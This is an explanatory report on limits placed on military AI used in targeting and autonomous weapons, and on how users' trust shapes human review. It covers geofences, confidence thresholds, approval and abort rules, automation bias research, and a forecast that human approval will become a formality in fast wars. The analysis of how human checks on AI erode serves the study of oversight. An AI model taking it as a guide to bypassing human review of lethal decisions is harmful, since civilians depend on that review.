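# Limits on AI That Can Deliver Lethal Force, and How Fast Its Users Come to Trust It

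## Weapons, targeting aids and the meaning of trust

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, find and rank possible targets and, in some weapons, attack a target that no person has picked. The result can be what militaries call a kinetic effect, meaning physical damage, injury or death from a weapon rather than the effects of jamming or hacking. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already requires attackers who use these systems to tell combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. For more than a decade, states have argued over whether weapons that choose their own targets need additional rules. In November 2026, a treaty conference in Geneva agreed only to continue working for another two years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

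The first question is what a system may attack, where, when, how often and on whose authority. The second is how the people who work with the system come to believe or doubt its output. It is hard to answer either question alone, because many of the limits on these systems consist of a person whose job is to check the output.

### The steps of a strike

Military doctrines divide the targeting process in different ways. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff teach a cycle of six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the result. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several doctrines into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*: set goals, identify targets and the means to attack them, carry out the mission, and assess the attack. The mission has its own sequence,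 which a US Army manual lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For most purposes, five steps are enough: finding, identifying, approving, attacking and assessing. The example strike used here comes mostly from a hypothetical case in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, with the added assumption that it takes place near a village.

Finding targets comes first, and staff have far more material than they can read. In the imagined case, software combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed unusual military movement. It produces a ranked list of targets. Each entry gives a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage, meaning the harm a strike would do to civilians and their property.

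Identifying an object means establishing what it is and whether it may lawfully be attacked. Image-recognition software can label a shape as a rocket launcher, but the label doesn't establish whether attacking it is lawful. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, an entity starts on a candidate list and must be validated before it can join the lists from which staff nominate targets. Even then, calling it a target does not authorize an attack, since a legal assessment must come before any engagement. Identification comes late for targets that appear at short notice. Italy, in a reservation to the NATO (2016) edition of the doctrine, placed it in the "fix" step, when the mission is already under way.

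An analyst picks a target from the list and asks for strike options, and the software pairs aircraft or other platforms with suitable munitions. The analyst then learns that the vehicles are about to move and asks for options that use only forces already in position. The munition those forces have available has a larger blast radius, so the software revises its estimate of civilian harm. Before anyone approves the strike, the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to the village.

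The attack itself may involve no AI, if the weapon only flies to a set of coordinates. It may involve software that recognises the vehicle and steers the weapon over the last stretch. Or the weapon may search an area and pick a target.

Assessing is the last step in the cycle. Analysts judge what the strike hit and whether it achieved its purpose, perhaps using software that compares images from before and after. Users can also learn at this step whether the identification was right. If nobody finds out who was in the vehicles, the record shows a successful hit even if the identification was wrong.

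Blanchard and Bruun note that in real operations the phases can run in reverse or at the same time, and that a decision to use force may originate well before anyone fires.

### Who picks the target

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions of such software: describing a situation (for instance, by flagging a vehicle), predicting what will happen, and recommending an action. It can be used at any of the five steps. It cannot fire a weapon itself, and its output has no effect unless a person acts on it.

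Some weapons use a good deal of automation but attack only what a person has selected. US policy calls these weapons semi-autonomous, and the standard example is a homing missile that follows the tank its operator chose. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the person can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not qualify. The distinction matters because an instruction to attack any tank of a given model leaves the weapon to select which tank, and therefore which crew, to attack. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Chair of the UN expert group on these weapons made much the same distinction in September 2026, between a formation that the attackers had identified themselves and a category of objects from which the system chooses.

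An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It matches what its sensors detect against a stored description of a target, so the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explains. Such a weapon does not need AI, and some classifications include landmines. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot chooses the target and fires, even though nobody is aboard.

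A supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop. Many defences against incoming missiles work this way. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, Balis and O'Neill (2022) attribute this to speed, since these defences usually have to respond faster than the most experienced operator can.

People usually describe human control of a weapon in terms of a "loop". A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop monitors the weapon and can stop it, but the attack goes ahead if they do nothing. With the person out of the loop, the weapon attacks without approval or supervision.

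These labels describe the person's position but not what the person understands. Balis and O'Neill cite critics who argue that a supervisor may have no real control over a process whose circumstances and inputs are unfamiliar. This concern led to the stronger demand for "meaningful human control", which would require people to understand, direct and answer for each use of force. States disagree about exactly what it requires. The US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets no fixed degree of involvement.

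The classes are also hard to separate in use. A pilot may control a drone until jamming cuts the link, and onboard software then completes the attack. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats this "last mile targeting" as a separate topic. The software is carrying out a human choice if the pilot had already marked the target, but if it searches for a new one, the drone has become an autonomous weapon. The classes are harder still to tell apart because the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and people routinely treat the separate classes as one.

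### How software shapes a decision that a person makes

An officer who approves a strike on a system's advice formally makes the decision, but the software may already have determined much of it.

In the village example, the software might sift 4,000 objects and list 20. The officer can reject any of the 20 but never sees the other 3,980, which may include the most dangerous launcher in the area. Balis and O'Neill raise this problem of omission, in which an algorithm can determine which information people process without revealing what it left out. The order of the list also matters, because an officer short of time will start at the top. The software may omit strike options too, for example by offering three combinations of aircraft and bomb but not the possibility of waiting until the vehicles have driven clear of the houses.

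On a screen, an estimate of a bomb's blast radius can look as reliable as an estimate of how many people will be at home at four in the afternoon. The first follows from physics, but the second depends on predicting human behaviour, for which militaries lack accurate models and direct observations, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2025.

To check a recommendation properly, the officer would have to go back to the intercepts and images, which is the work the software is meant to save. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such recommendations are difficult to verify independently under time pressure. A second figure from the same system may not help, because if the software has mistaken a farm building for a depot, its estimate of civilian harm may start from the same mistake. Blanchard and Bruun describe how the human can become a "passive approver" of what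 the system recommends.

Balis and O'Neill go further and call the idea that AI merely assists a "reassuring illusion". They ask whether a lethal decision based on data that algorithms have mined, sifted and interpreted involves more human agency than one a machine carries out entirely. It can, because a person can still refuse. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once, but the same error in a decision-support system does harm only if someone acts on it. As Balis and O'Neill acknowledge, software that does the sifting may also leave people more attention for the judgments that matter. How much protection a person adds depends on what they do with the recommendation, which depends a great deal on how much they trust it.

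### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's expectation that a system will perform as needed when something is at stake. Balis and O'Neill observe that most definitions involve vulnerability, so there is no trust without risk. Trust between people usually also includes a belief in the other's goodwill, so some writers hold that the word should not be applied to machines, which have no motives to judge. Balis and O'Neill still apply it to machines, requiring only a positive expectation of how the system will behave. They add that a user's trust is often in both the system and the company or agency that provides it.

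Reliance describes whether the user follows, checks or overrides the system. It does not always match the user's trust. An analyst whose software has identified military lorries correctly for months may expect it to be right again today, but still check the drone footage for every lorry because her unit requires a second source and a mistake could kill a family. She trusts the system without relying on it. A crew with seconds to stop a missile, however, may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer what users believed from a log of what they accepted, or predict what users will do from a questionnaire about their beliefs.

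Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system, and those who build and maintain it, deserve trust, regardless of what users feel. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability in the conditions of use.

Trust is hard to calibrate largely because a system's accuracy depends on where it is used. Suppose the lorry software is right 95 times in 100 in open desert and 70 times in 100 in a town full of civilian traffic. A user who expects 95 has calibrated trust in the desert but will trust the system far too much if the unit moves into the town, although neither the user nor the software has changed. Another user, who first used the system in the town and expects 70 everywhere, will trust it too little in the desert. A single percentage also treats calling a bus a troop carrier the same as calling a troop carrier a bus.

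Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Either error can kill civilians or waste good equipment. An officer may bomb a bus after accepting a false "launcher" label or after overruling a correct warning that the vehicle is a bus. An officer can also leave a launcher free to fire by accepting a false "civilian" label or rejecting a correct "launcher" label. Balis and O'Neill therefore treat too little trust as potentially just as risky as too much.

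### Where limits and trust meet

Limits on a system determine what its users experience, and their trust depends on that experience. If a commander permits the lorry software only in open desert, after six months its users will have seen it succeed about 95 times in 100 but learned nothing about how it performs in towns. If a second analyst screens every recommendation before it reaches the approving officer, the officer sees very few errors and may think the software more accurate than it is. If a commander forbids the system, its intended users have no experience of it, and their opinion will come from rumour or the manufacturer.

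Trust also affects how well some limits work. If engineers build a weapon so that it cannot fire outside a set area, and the mechanism works, that limit holds however much the operator trusts the weapon. But a rule that a person must approve each attack works only if that person would notice a bad recommendation and refuse it. As trust grows, the person tends to check less, going from studying the footage to looking at the summary and then perhaps to just clicking, while the written rule stays the same. With too little trust, the person redoes all the analysis by hand, and a sound system brings no gain.

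Both effects matter to any decision to loosen a limit. A commander who wants to give a system wider authority will probably point to its record, which may show several thousand recommendations that officers approved without objection. That record would look the same whether the system was very good or the officers had stopped checking the recommendations.

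## What can be limited: targets, places, time and authority

A commander gives a weapon wider authority by loosening a specific limit, which may be on what it can attack, where or when it can attack, how many attacks it can make, the confidence level its software must reach, or the part a person plays. Each limit prevents some mistakes but not others, and each makes the weapon less useful in a different way.

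The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that autonomous weapons need such limits because the person who activates one gives up the choice of target. That person must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Nobody could do that for a weapon free to roam a province for a week. Limits reduce the possible strikes to a set that a person can assess. The argument assumes that an attack legally begins at activation, which some dispute, but even if it begins later, nobody chooses the target after launch.

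### Types of target

The ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. This would rule out attacks on people and on civilian objects that have temporarily become lawful targets, such as a hotel full of troops. A warship will still be military when the weapon reaches it, but a requisitioned civilian vehicle is a lawful target only while it serves the enemy's military action, which may have ended before the strike. Military hardware is also easier for sensors to recognise. The ICRC says a weapon is unlikely to confuse a submarine with a merchant ship, whereas a utility truck carrying soldiers has the same shape as one carrying a fleeing family.

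Limiting a weapon to targets that match a set profile, such as a tank's, doesn't protect people nearby, since a tank parked beside a school still matches. The limit fails completely when the profile matches the wrong object or a good enemy decoy. How much military usefulness the weapon loses depends on the opponent. An army fighting armoured brigades loses little, but one fighting men in pick-up trucks may find the weapon nearly useless.

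People are much harder to classify. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He is a lawful target during the theft if he means to help the other side, but he remains protected if he is stealing for his own gain. A camera would record the same thing in either case. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can also look like one about to raise it. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, but the proposal is still in dispute.

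### Area, duration and number of attacks

Engineers can enforce an area limit with a geofence, a boundary on a digital map that the weapon's software compares with the weapon's position. The software blocks strikes outside the boundary but allows them on anything inside that matches the target profile. If false navigation signals give the weapon the wrong position, it will apply the boundary in the wrong place. Civilians can also enter the area, so some militaries put up barriers around it.

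It is hard to draw a tight boundary around moving targets. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. At 30 kilometres an hour, tanks can travel 10 kilometres in that time, so a boundary sure to contain them would enclose about 314 square kilometres. In the example, the formation has also scattered by the time the drones arrive. US policy leaves it unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even inside a fixed area.

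A time limit restricts how much can change between activation and attack. It prevents a weapon launched against a column at noon from striking whatever is on the road at dusk, but it can't prevent a mistake in the first minute. It also rules out lying in wait, which is much of the appeal of loitering munitions, drones that circle until a target appears. Even a short window may be too long for some targets, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded can become protected from attack within seconds.

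The U.S. Department of Defense requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If they can't, they must stop or get more input from the operator. The department's directive sets no numerical limits on time or area, so it allows a long search over a large area if the commander intends one.

A cap on the number of attacks limits how often the software can repeat an error, though it makes no single attack more accurate. If the software mistakes every bus for a troop carrier, a cap of two means it can attack at most two buses. There is also a legal reason for a cap. The ICRC points out that the military value of destroying identical objects changes as the fighting develops, so a degree of civilian harm that was acceptable for the first supply lorry may be excessive for the tenth. A cap becomes a disadvantage when the enemy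 attacks in large numbers and the defence reaches its limit. Caps also fail if they apply only to each weapon, since 50 drones limited to two attacks each can still carry out 100. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes limits on duration, area and scale as a way to keep human judgement tied to a specific attack, which is hard to do when one launch order leads to a hundred strikes.

### Confidence thresholds

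Recognition software usually gives each object a score, often between 0 and 1, and the system ignores anything that scores below a chosen threshold. In the hypothetical case below, the software scores 100 rocket launchers and 900 civilian lorries, and the weapon attacks every vehicle that reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | Launchers attacked | Launchers missed | Lorries attacked | Share of attacks that are correct |
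|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 51% |
| 0.70 | 85 | 15 | 35 | 71% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 25 | 75 | 1 | 96% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 spares 55 lorries and lets 10 more launchers escape. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 spares only nine more lorries and lets another 35 launchers escape. The best threshold depends on what a launcher will do if it survives and who is in the lorries, and the software has no information about either. In a decision-support system, a threshold of 0.90 would keep 40 of the launchers off the analyst's screen.

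Every vehicle attacked in the 0.90 row scored at least 0.9, yet only 86% of them were launchers. The two figures differ because the score measures resemblance. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* explains that a machine-learning system may label an object a missile according to how closely it matches the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. How often such a match is correct depends on what other objects are in the camera's view.

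Suppose the unit moves to a town where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers and the rest are lorries, and it keeps the same software and the same threshold of 0.90. The software still finds 60% of the launchers, so it attacks six of them. It also still mistakes one lorry in 90 for a launcher, so it attacks 11 lorries. Only six of its 17 attacks hit launchers, which means it is right about 35% of the time.

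That calculation assumes that the software recognises vehicles as well in the town as it did before. It may do worse if its training data don't represent the new place, and the ICRC warns that an enemy's deception can quickly make training data obsolete. A plywood copy of a real launcher might score 0.95. The only sound way to learn how often a score of 0.9 is correct in the new place is to check what many vehicles with that score there really were and count the correct identifications.

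Some outputs also give a single confidence figure for several claims. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank which poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. Even if 85% is a fair figure for identifying the vehicle as an enemy tank, judging the threat and choosing artillery depend on different evidence.

### Approval, the power to abort and lost contact

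Requiring a person to approve each attack prevents strikes that no one has authorized, but it doesn't stop errors the approver fails to notice, and people vary a great deal in what they notice. It also takes time and requires a working radio link and someone's attention for every target. One operator can't seriously examine 50 targets that 50 drones find in the same minute.

The power to abort requires less of the operator because the attack proceeds unless someone intervenes. Under US policy, the operator of a supervised weapon should be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". To do so, the operator must see the error, decide and get the command through in time. If a drone dives for five seconds and the operator needs six to realise that the vehicle is an ambulance, the drone will hit it even if the abort button works.

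A weapon can shut itself down when it loses contact with its operator. Self-deactivation prevents attacks that nobody can stop any more, but it doesn't help if the link is working and the operator isn't watching. A drone that comes down with a live warhead is still dangerous, and the ICRC asks for self-destruction or self-neutralization where necessary.

A rule that every weapon must shut down when it loses contact with its operator has a serious military drawback, because an enemy could defeat the weapon with a jammer. Manufacturers have often built weapons that keep operating without contact, which the rule would prohibit. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target the operator had selected after the data link failed, according to Just Security. The Russian V2U goes further and can reportedly find, select and attack targets where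 no radio control is possible.

The US directive has no such blanket rule. It lists jamming and degraded communications as possible causes of failure and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It specifies that minimising doesn't mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level by never attacking. A weapon that goes outside its permitted time or area must stop or seek operator input, so it must stop if its link to the operator is down.

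### Review before development and fielding

Senior review can keep a weapon out of service. The United States requires it twice for most autonomous weapons, before formal development and again before fielding. Each time, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary of defense for policy and one other under secretary must approve. At the second review, the other under secretary is the one who oversees acquisition. The first review checks, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that plans exist for realistic tests. The second requires test results, operator training and a completed legal review. A substantial change in the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures triggers a new review.

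Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously, and so are supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in urgent cases. The semi-autonomous exemption may be wider than it looks. Just Security notes that militaries field some weapons as semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy, even though the machines can operate fully autonomously. How much scrutiny such a weapon gets seems to depend on how officials interpret the word "intended".

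Reviewers also can't foresee every use. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for human control at the time of use. The senior officials may have approved a drone for open desert on excellent evidence, but they won't be there when a battalion first wants to fly it over a suburb.

The main drawback of review is delay, which can get people killed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed in September 2026 to get anti-drone defences to troops faster. The memo covers a broader set of approvals than the senior review. In it, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, asks for legal reviews within 10 days, and allows interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable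 risk. He issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. An interim approval gives soldiers under drone attack a defence sooner, so they also start using it and forming opinions of it before the long-term paperwork is complete.

### Limits in the machine and limits on paper

Limits can be built into a weapon's hardware or software, or they can be procedural, set out in orders, checklists or manuals that work only when people follow them. A commander can impose many of the same restraints either way, for example by programming a geofence or by telling the crew not to fire beyond a river.

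Procedural limits erode as users grow confident because someone has to make the effort to follow them each time. If the software works well, an analyst who checks a second source for every target will find that nearly all the checks change nothing, and after two hundred of them, skipping one feels sensible. A geofence can fail for other reasons, but it requires no effort from the operator, so confidence doesn't weaken it.

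Many limits combine the two forms. Engineers can build a weapon that won't fire until someone presses "approve", but they can't make that person think before pressing it. A threshold is also built in, but if the crew can lower it from a menu, only the rule about who may use the menu protects it. Self-deactivation after lost contact has to be built into the machine, because a drone that has lost contact can't receive orders.

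Institutions that are confident in a system can also remove its built-in limits by ordering a software update or buying a different model. That decision usually leaves a record, but an analyst can stop opening the footage without telling anyone.

The difference between the classes may be small, as Anduril's Altius drones show. They can carry out a whole mission by themselves, according to Just Security, and the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. Just Security attributes this to both system design and standard operating procedure. To the extent that it depends on procedure, a new order could end it. Written doctrine can also change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reported that revised US targeting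 doctrine describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### A ship and a town

The same rules could apply to a gun that defends a warship against missiles and a drone that searches a town for enemy fighters. Both would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, within 5 kilometres, for 30 minutes and no more than 20 times. The software would have to score a target at 0.9 or higher. A person would have to approve each attack and could abort it, and the weapon would shut down after ten seconds without contact.

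Most of these limits barely restrict the ship's gun. An incoming missile is a military object with nobody aboard, and few other things fly low and fast straight at a warship. At sea, the 5-kilometre circle may contain no civilians at all. The crew can renew the 30 minutes as often as they like, and contact is easy to keep because the operator is on board, connected by cable. The cap matters only in a mass attack, and in an empty sea the captain can safely ask for a higher one. US policy also exempts supervised defences of this type from senior review. The ease of meeting these limits helps explain why current practice, apart from mines, looks much like this. By the ICRC's account, militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against military objects where civilians are absent, and almost always under live supervision.

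Requiring human approval before firing makes it harder for a ship to defend itself against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses 5 kilometres in about 17 seconds, and the crew may face several at once. Giving the crew the power to abort is a more practical limit in this case.

The first rule ends the drone's mission, because fighters are people. If a commander makes an exception, a circle with a 5-kilometre radius covers about 79 square kilometres, enough for the whole town, while a fighter can walk out of one with a 100-metre radius in little more than a minute. During the 30 minutes, people come home, get wounded or surrender. Twenty attacks could kill 20 residents before anyone finds the fault. Walls and jammers interrupt the radio link, so the drone keeps shutting down.

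Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A score of 0.99 for "man with a rifle" may be right about the rifle, but police officers carry rifles too, and the ICRC lists law enforcement officials among those whom biased outputs could endanger. If fighters are a small share of the people in view, even a low error rate could flag many residents as fighters, as in the lorry example.

Requiring approval is a serious handicap on the ship but less of one over the town while the link holds, because a drone watching a doorway can often wait two minutes for an answer. The other limits either stop the mission or fail to separate fighters from residents, so most of the protection for the people in the street depends on what the approver can make out on the video.

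## What human approval catches

The officer who approves strikes over that town refuses some of the software's wrong recommendations, and the other wrong ones become attacks. The officer will also refuse some correct recommendations. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer refuses. It means little without the share of correct recommendations refused, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate.

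A log of approvals doesn't show what share of errors people catch, so researchers plant errors and count how many are caught. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures on corporate greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI. The workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A single catch rate is therefore an average over easy and hard errors. In targeting, a strike point in the middle of a lake might be as easy to catch as a confused digit, but it is much harder to notice that a correctly recognised lorry is not a lawful target.

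### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to catch defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI coding agent to write short programs, and planted defects that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants, who had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions, found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. Some of that gap may be time spent repairing defects after finding them, so the figures don't prove that participants would have fixed the other programs with five more minutes.

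Extra time helps a reviewer little without evidence that hasn't come through the software. For a strike, that could be the original footage, data from a different sensor or a call to a unit nearby. The reviewer also has to understand what the evidence shows. In the programming experiment, beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

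The reviewer must also have the authority to reject a recommendation. An analyst who can only comment on it may catch an error without preventing the strike.

Finally, refusing shouldn't be harder or riskier for the reviewer than approving. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those workers let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. A military form that requires a written reason for refusing but not for approving would probably make officers refuse less often too. Concern for their careers can discourage them even more. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that an officer who overrides the system and turns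 out to be wrong takes the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the AI.

### A day of 1,000 recommendations

A hypothetical unit's software makes 1,000 recommendations a day, 100 of them wrong. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 167 hours of work, which would occupy 21 people for eight hours. Reviewing each for 20 seconds would take about 5.6 hours, which one person could do. The slow review is assumed to catch 80% of the errors and wrongly refuse 5% of the correct recommendations, while the quick one catches 20% and wrongly refuses 2%.

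| Review of each recommendation | Reviewer-hours | Wrong, refused | Wrong, approved | Correct, refused | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 20 | 80 | 18 | 8.3% |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |

Both reviews nominally put a human in the loop for every attack, but the quick one lowers the share of wrong attacks only from 10% to 8.3%. The slow review takes 161 more hours than the quick one and stops 60 more errors, or about 2.7 hours of work for each additional error stopped. That time is worth spending if the error would be an attack on a family's house, but perhaps not if it would be an attack on an empty shed.

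In the slow review, people also refuse 27 more correct recommendations. The assumption that careful people do this more often has some support, since Beck and colleagues found that workers who took longer rejected more of the correct figures.

Human correction can also make matters worse when the machine is better at the task. US Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because correcting the computer by hand makes a crash more likely (Kahn 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). In the example where a reviewer catches 80 errors but loses 45 good recommendations, the reviewer is justified only if catching those errors does more good than losing those recommendations does harm.

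### Why a reliable machine weakens the check on it

Suppose the software improves until only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong. An officer who spends ten minutes on each one reviews 48 in an eight-hour day and encounters an error about once every 21 working days. With the original software, the same officer would have encountered nearly five a day. Checks that so rarely change a decision are easy to skip, as with the analyst's second source.

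Psychologists have long studied this problem in aviation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Each person steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and had to catch any the routine missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low, and for others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing missed malfunctions than people whose routine varied.

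*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier version of the experiment with 24 adults. The simulation produced 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The automated routine caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and nine (56.25%) at low reliability. People whose routine kept changing were catching more than 80% of its failures after the fourth ten-minute block, while detection stayed low among those whose routine never changed. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the people in the unchanging group improved but still didn't reach the other group's level.

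Surprisingly, people with a constantly poor routine did not do significantly better than people with a constantly good one, although they had seven failures to catch every ten minutes instead of two. So the rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation. The researchers proposed that people settle early on a fixed view of a device that always behaves the same way. A highly reliable targeting system would give its users both problems, because its errors are rare and its behaviour hardly changes from week to week.

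In the 1993 experiment, people who had nothing to do except watch for malfunctions noticed the routine's failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability. This suggests that a commander could reduce the problem by giving reviewers no other duties. That may not be enough, because later research has also found automation bias in people doing a single task. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) relate the bias more to mental load than to the number of tasks. They also cite earlier work in which undue trust became more likely as the machine's accuracy rose and as its output became harder to check.

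Attention may fade again soon after an error restores it. In the programming experiment, some participants met a hidden defect immediately after the agent had visibly failed, and they resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. Others had one correct task in between, and they resolved it in one of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Reviewers also can't be relied on to notice their own lapses. In 34 of the 43 cases where a participant missed the defect and rated their confidence, the rating was four or five out of five.

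More reliable software can still let fewer errors through when reviewers become less careful. Software that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 recommendations, so even with no review it does better than the original software with a careful reviewer, which let 20 through. The danger comes when conditions change. If the unit moves to a town where the software is right only 70% of the time, the software will make 300 errors a day, and reviewers who have slipped to a 20% catch rate will approve 240 of them. Improving the software may also leave errors that are harder to see. If engineers mostly remove confused-digit errors, the rest will resemble the rule-based errors that Beck's workers caught 31% of the time, and the catch rate will fall even if reviewers stay as alert as before.

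Trained officers might be less prone to automation bias than people in laboratories. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four had experts working on tasks that fitted their jobs. Some of the nine did too, but their evidence of bias was much weaker. Many of the others used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. An officer deciding on a strike has a great deal at stake, but may also be tired and short of time. A later section covers an experiment with West Point cadets that comes closer to that setting.

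### Seeing the machine's answer first

An officer who sees only a picture has to work out what the vehicle is. If the screen also shows the label "launcher, 0.93", the officer only has to decide whether that seems right. People's judgments tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Amoroso and colleagues apply this to target lists and add that the machine's recommendation is easy to see, while the reasons to reject it take effort to find.

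This matters most when an organisation adds reviewers. If a second officer also catches 80% of errors and judges independently of the first, only four of the 100 errors get past both. But if both officers start from the same label and cropped image, the second may miss the same 20 errors as the first.

Seeing the machine's answer can improve a person's judgment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which people answered questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A person reviewing strikes is there to catch the machine's errors, and the test doesn't clearly show that seeing its answers helps with that.

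One remedy is to make people decide before they see the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this reduced over-reliance. In the lorry example, the screen could show the footage without a label and ask the officer to record "launcher", "lorry" or "can't tell". It would then reveal the software's answer, and any disagreement would go to a second person. The officer would still be looking at a vehicle that the software had picked out, so the officer's judgement would be only partly independent. The procedure also takes time, and a unit in a hurry might drop it.

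Explanations are a less dependable remedy than making people put effort into verification. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias, and that they can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple. *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations help only when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. An arrow pointing to the launch tube in a clear photograph might meet that condition, but a paragraph about patterns in six months of intercepted calls would not.

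Showing reviewers more evidence won't help all of them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between users who follow the machine without checking the available evidence and users who know of contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway. Showing the footage by default may help an officer who never opened it. An officer who has seen a child in the doorway and still approves the strike because the system rated the building highly needs different training, or a commander who will back a refusal.

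### When approval becomes a formality

Two professors at the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024), argue that human approval will fail in high-intensity war. Sensors and drones will require decisions faster than people can make them, and nobody will be able to slow the pace. Recommendations will go out of date while they wait for approval. Officers will then improvise. They may bundle many recommendations into one approval, accept the AI's advice with little scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. An officer who signs once for 40 targets has formally approved them all but may know almost nothing about any of them. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems able to make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable.

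Their account of the queue is plausible, but it is a forecast supported mostly by press accounts of 20-second reviews in Gaza and reasoning about mental strain. Amoroso and colleagues start from much the same worry but reach the opposite conclusion, that militaries should resist the race for speed. They usefully distinguish time that is scarce because of the situation from time that is scarce because superiors demand a faster pace.

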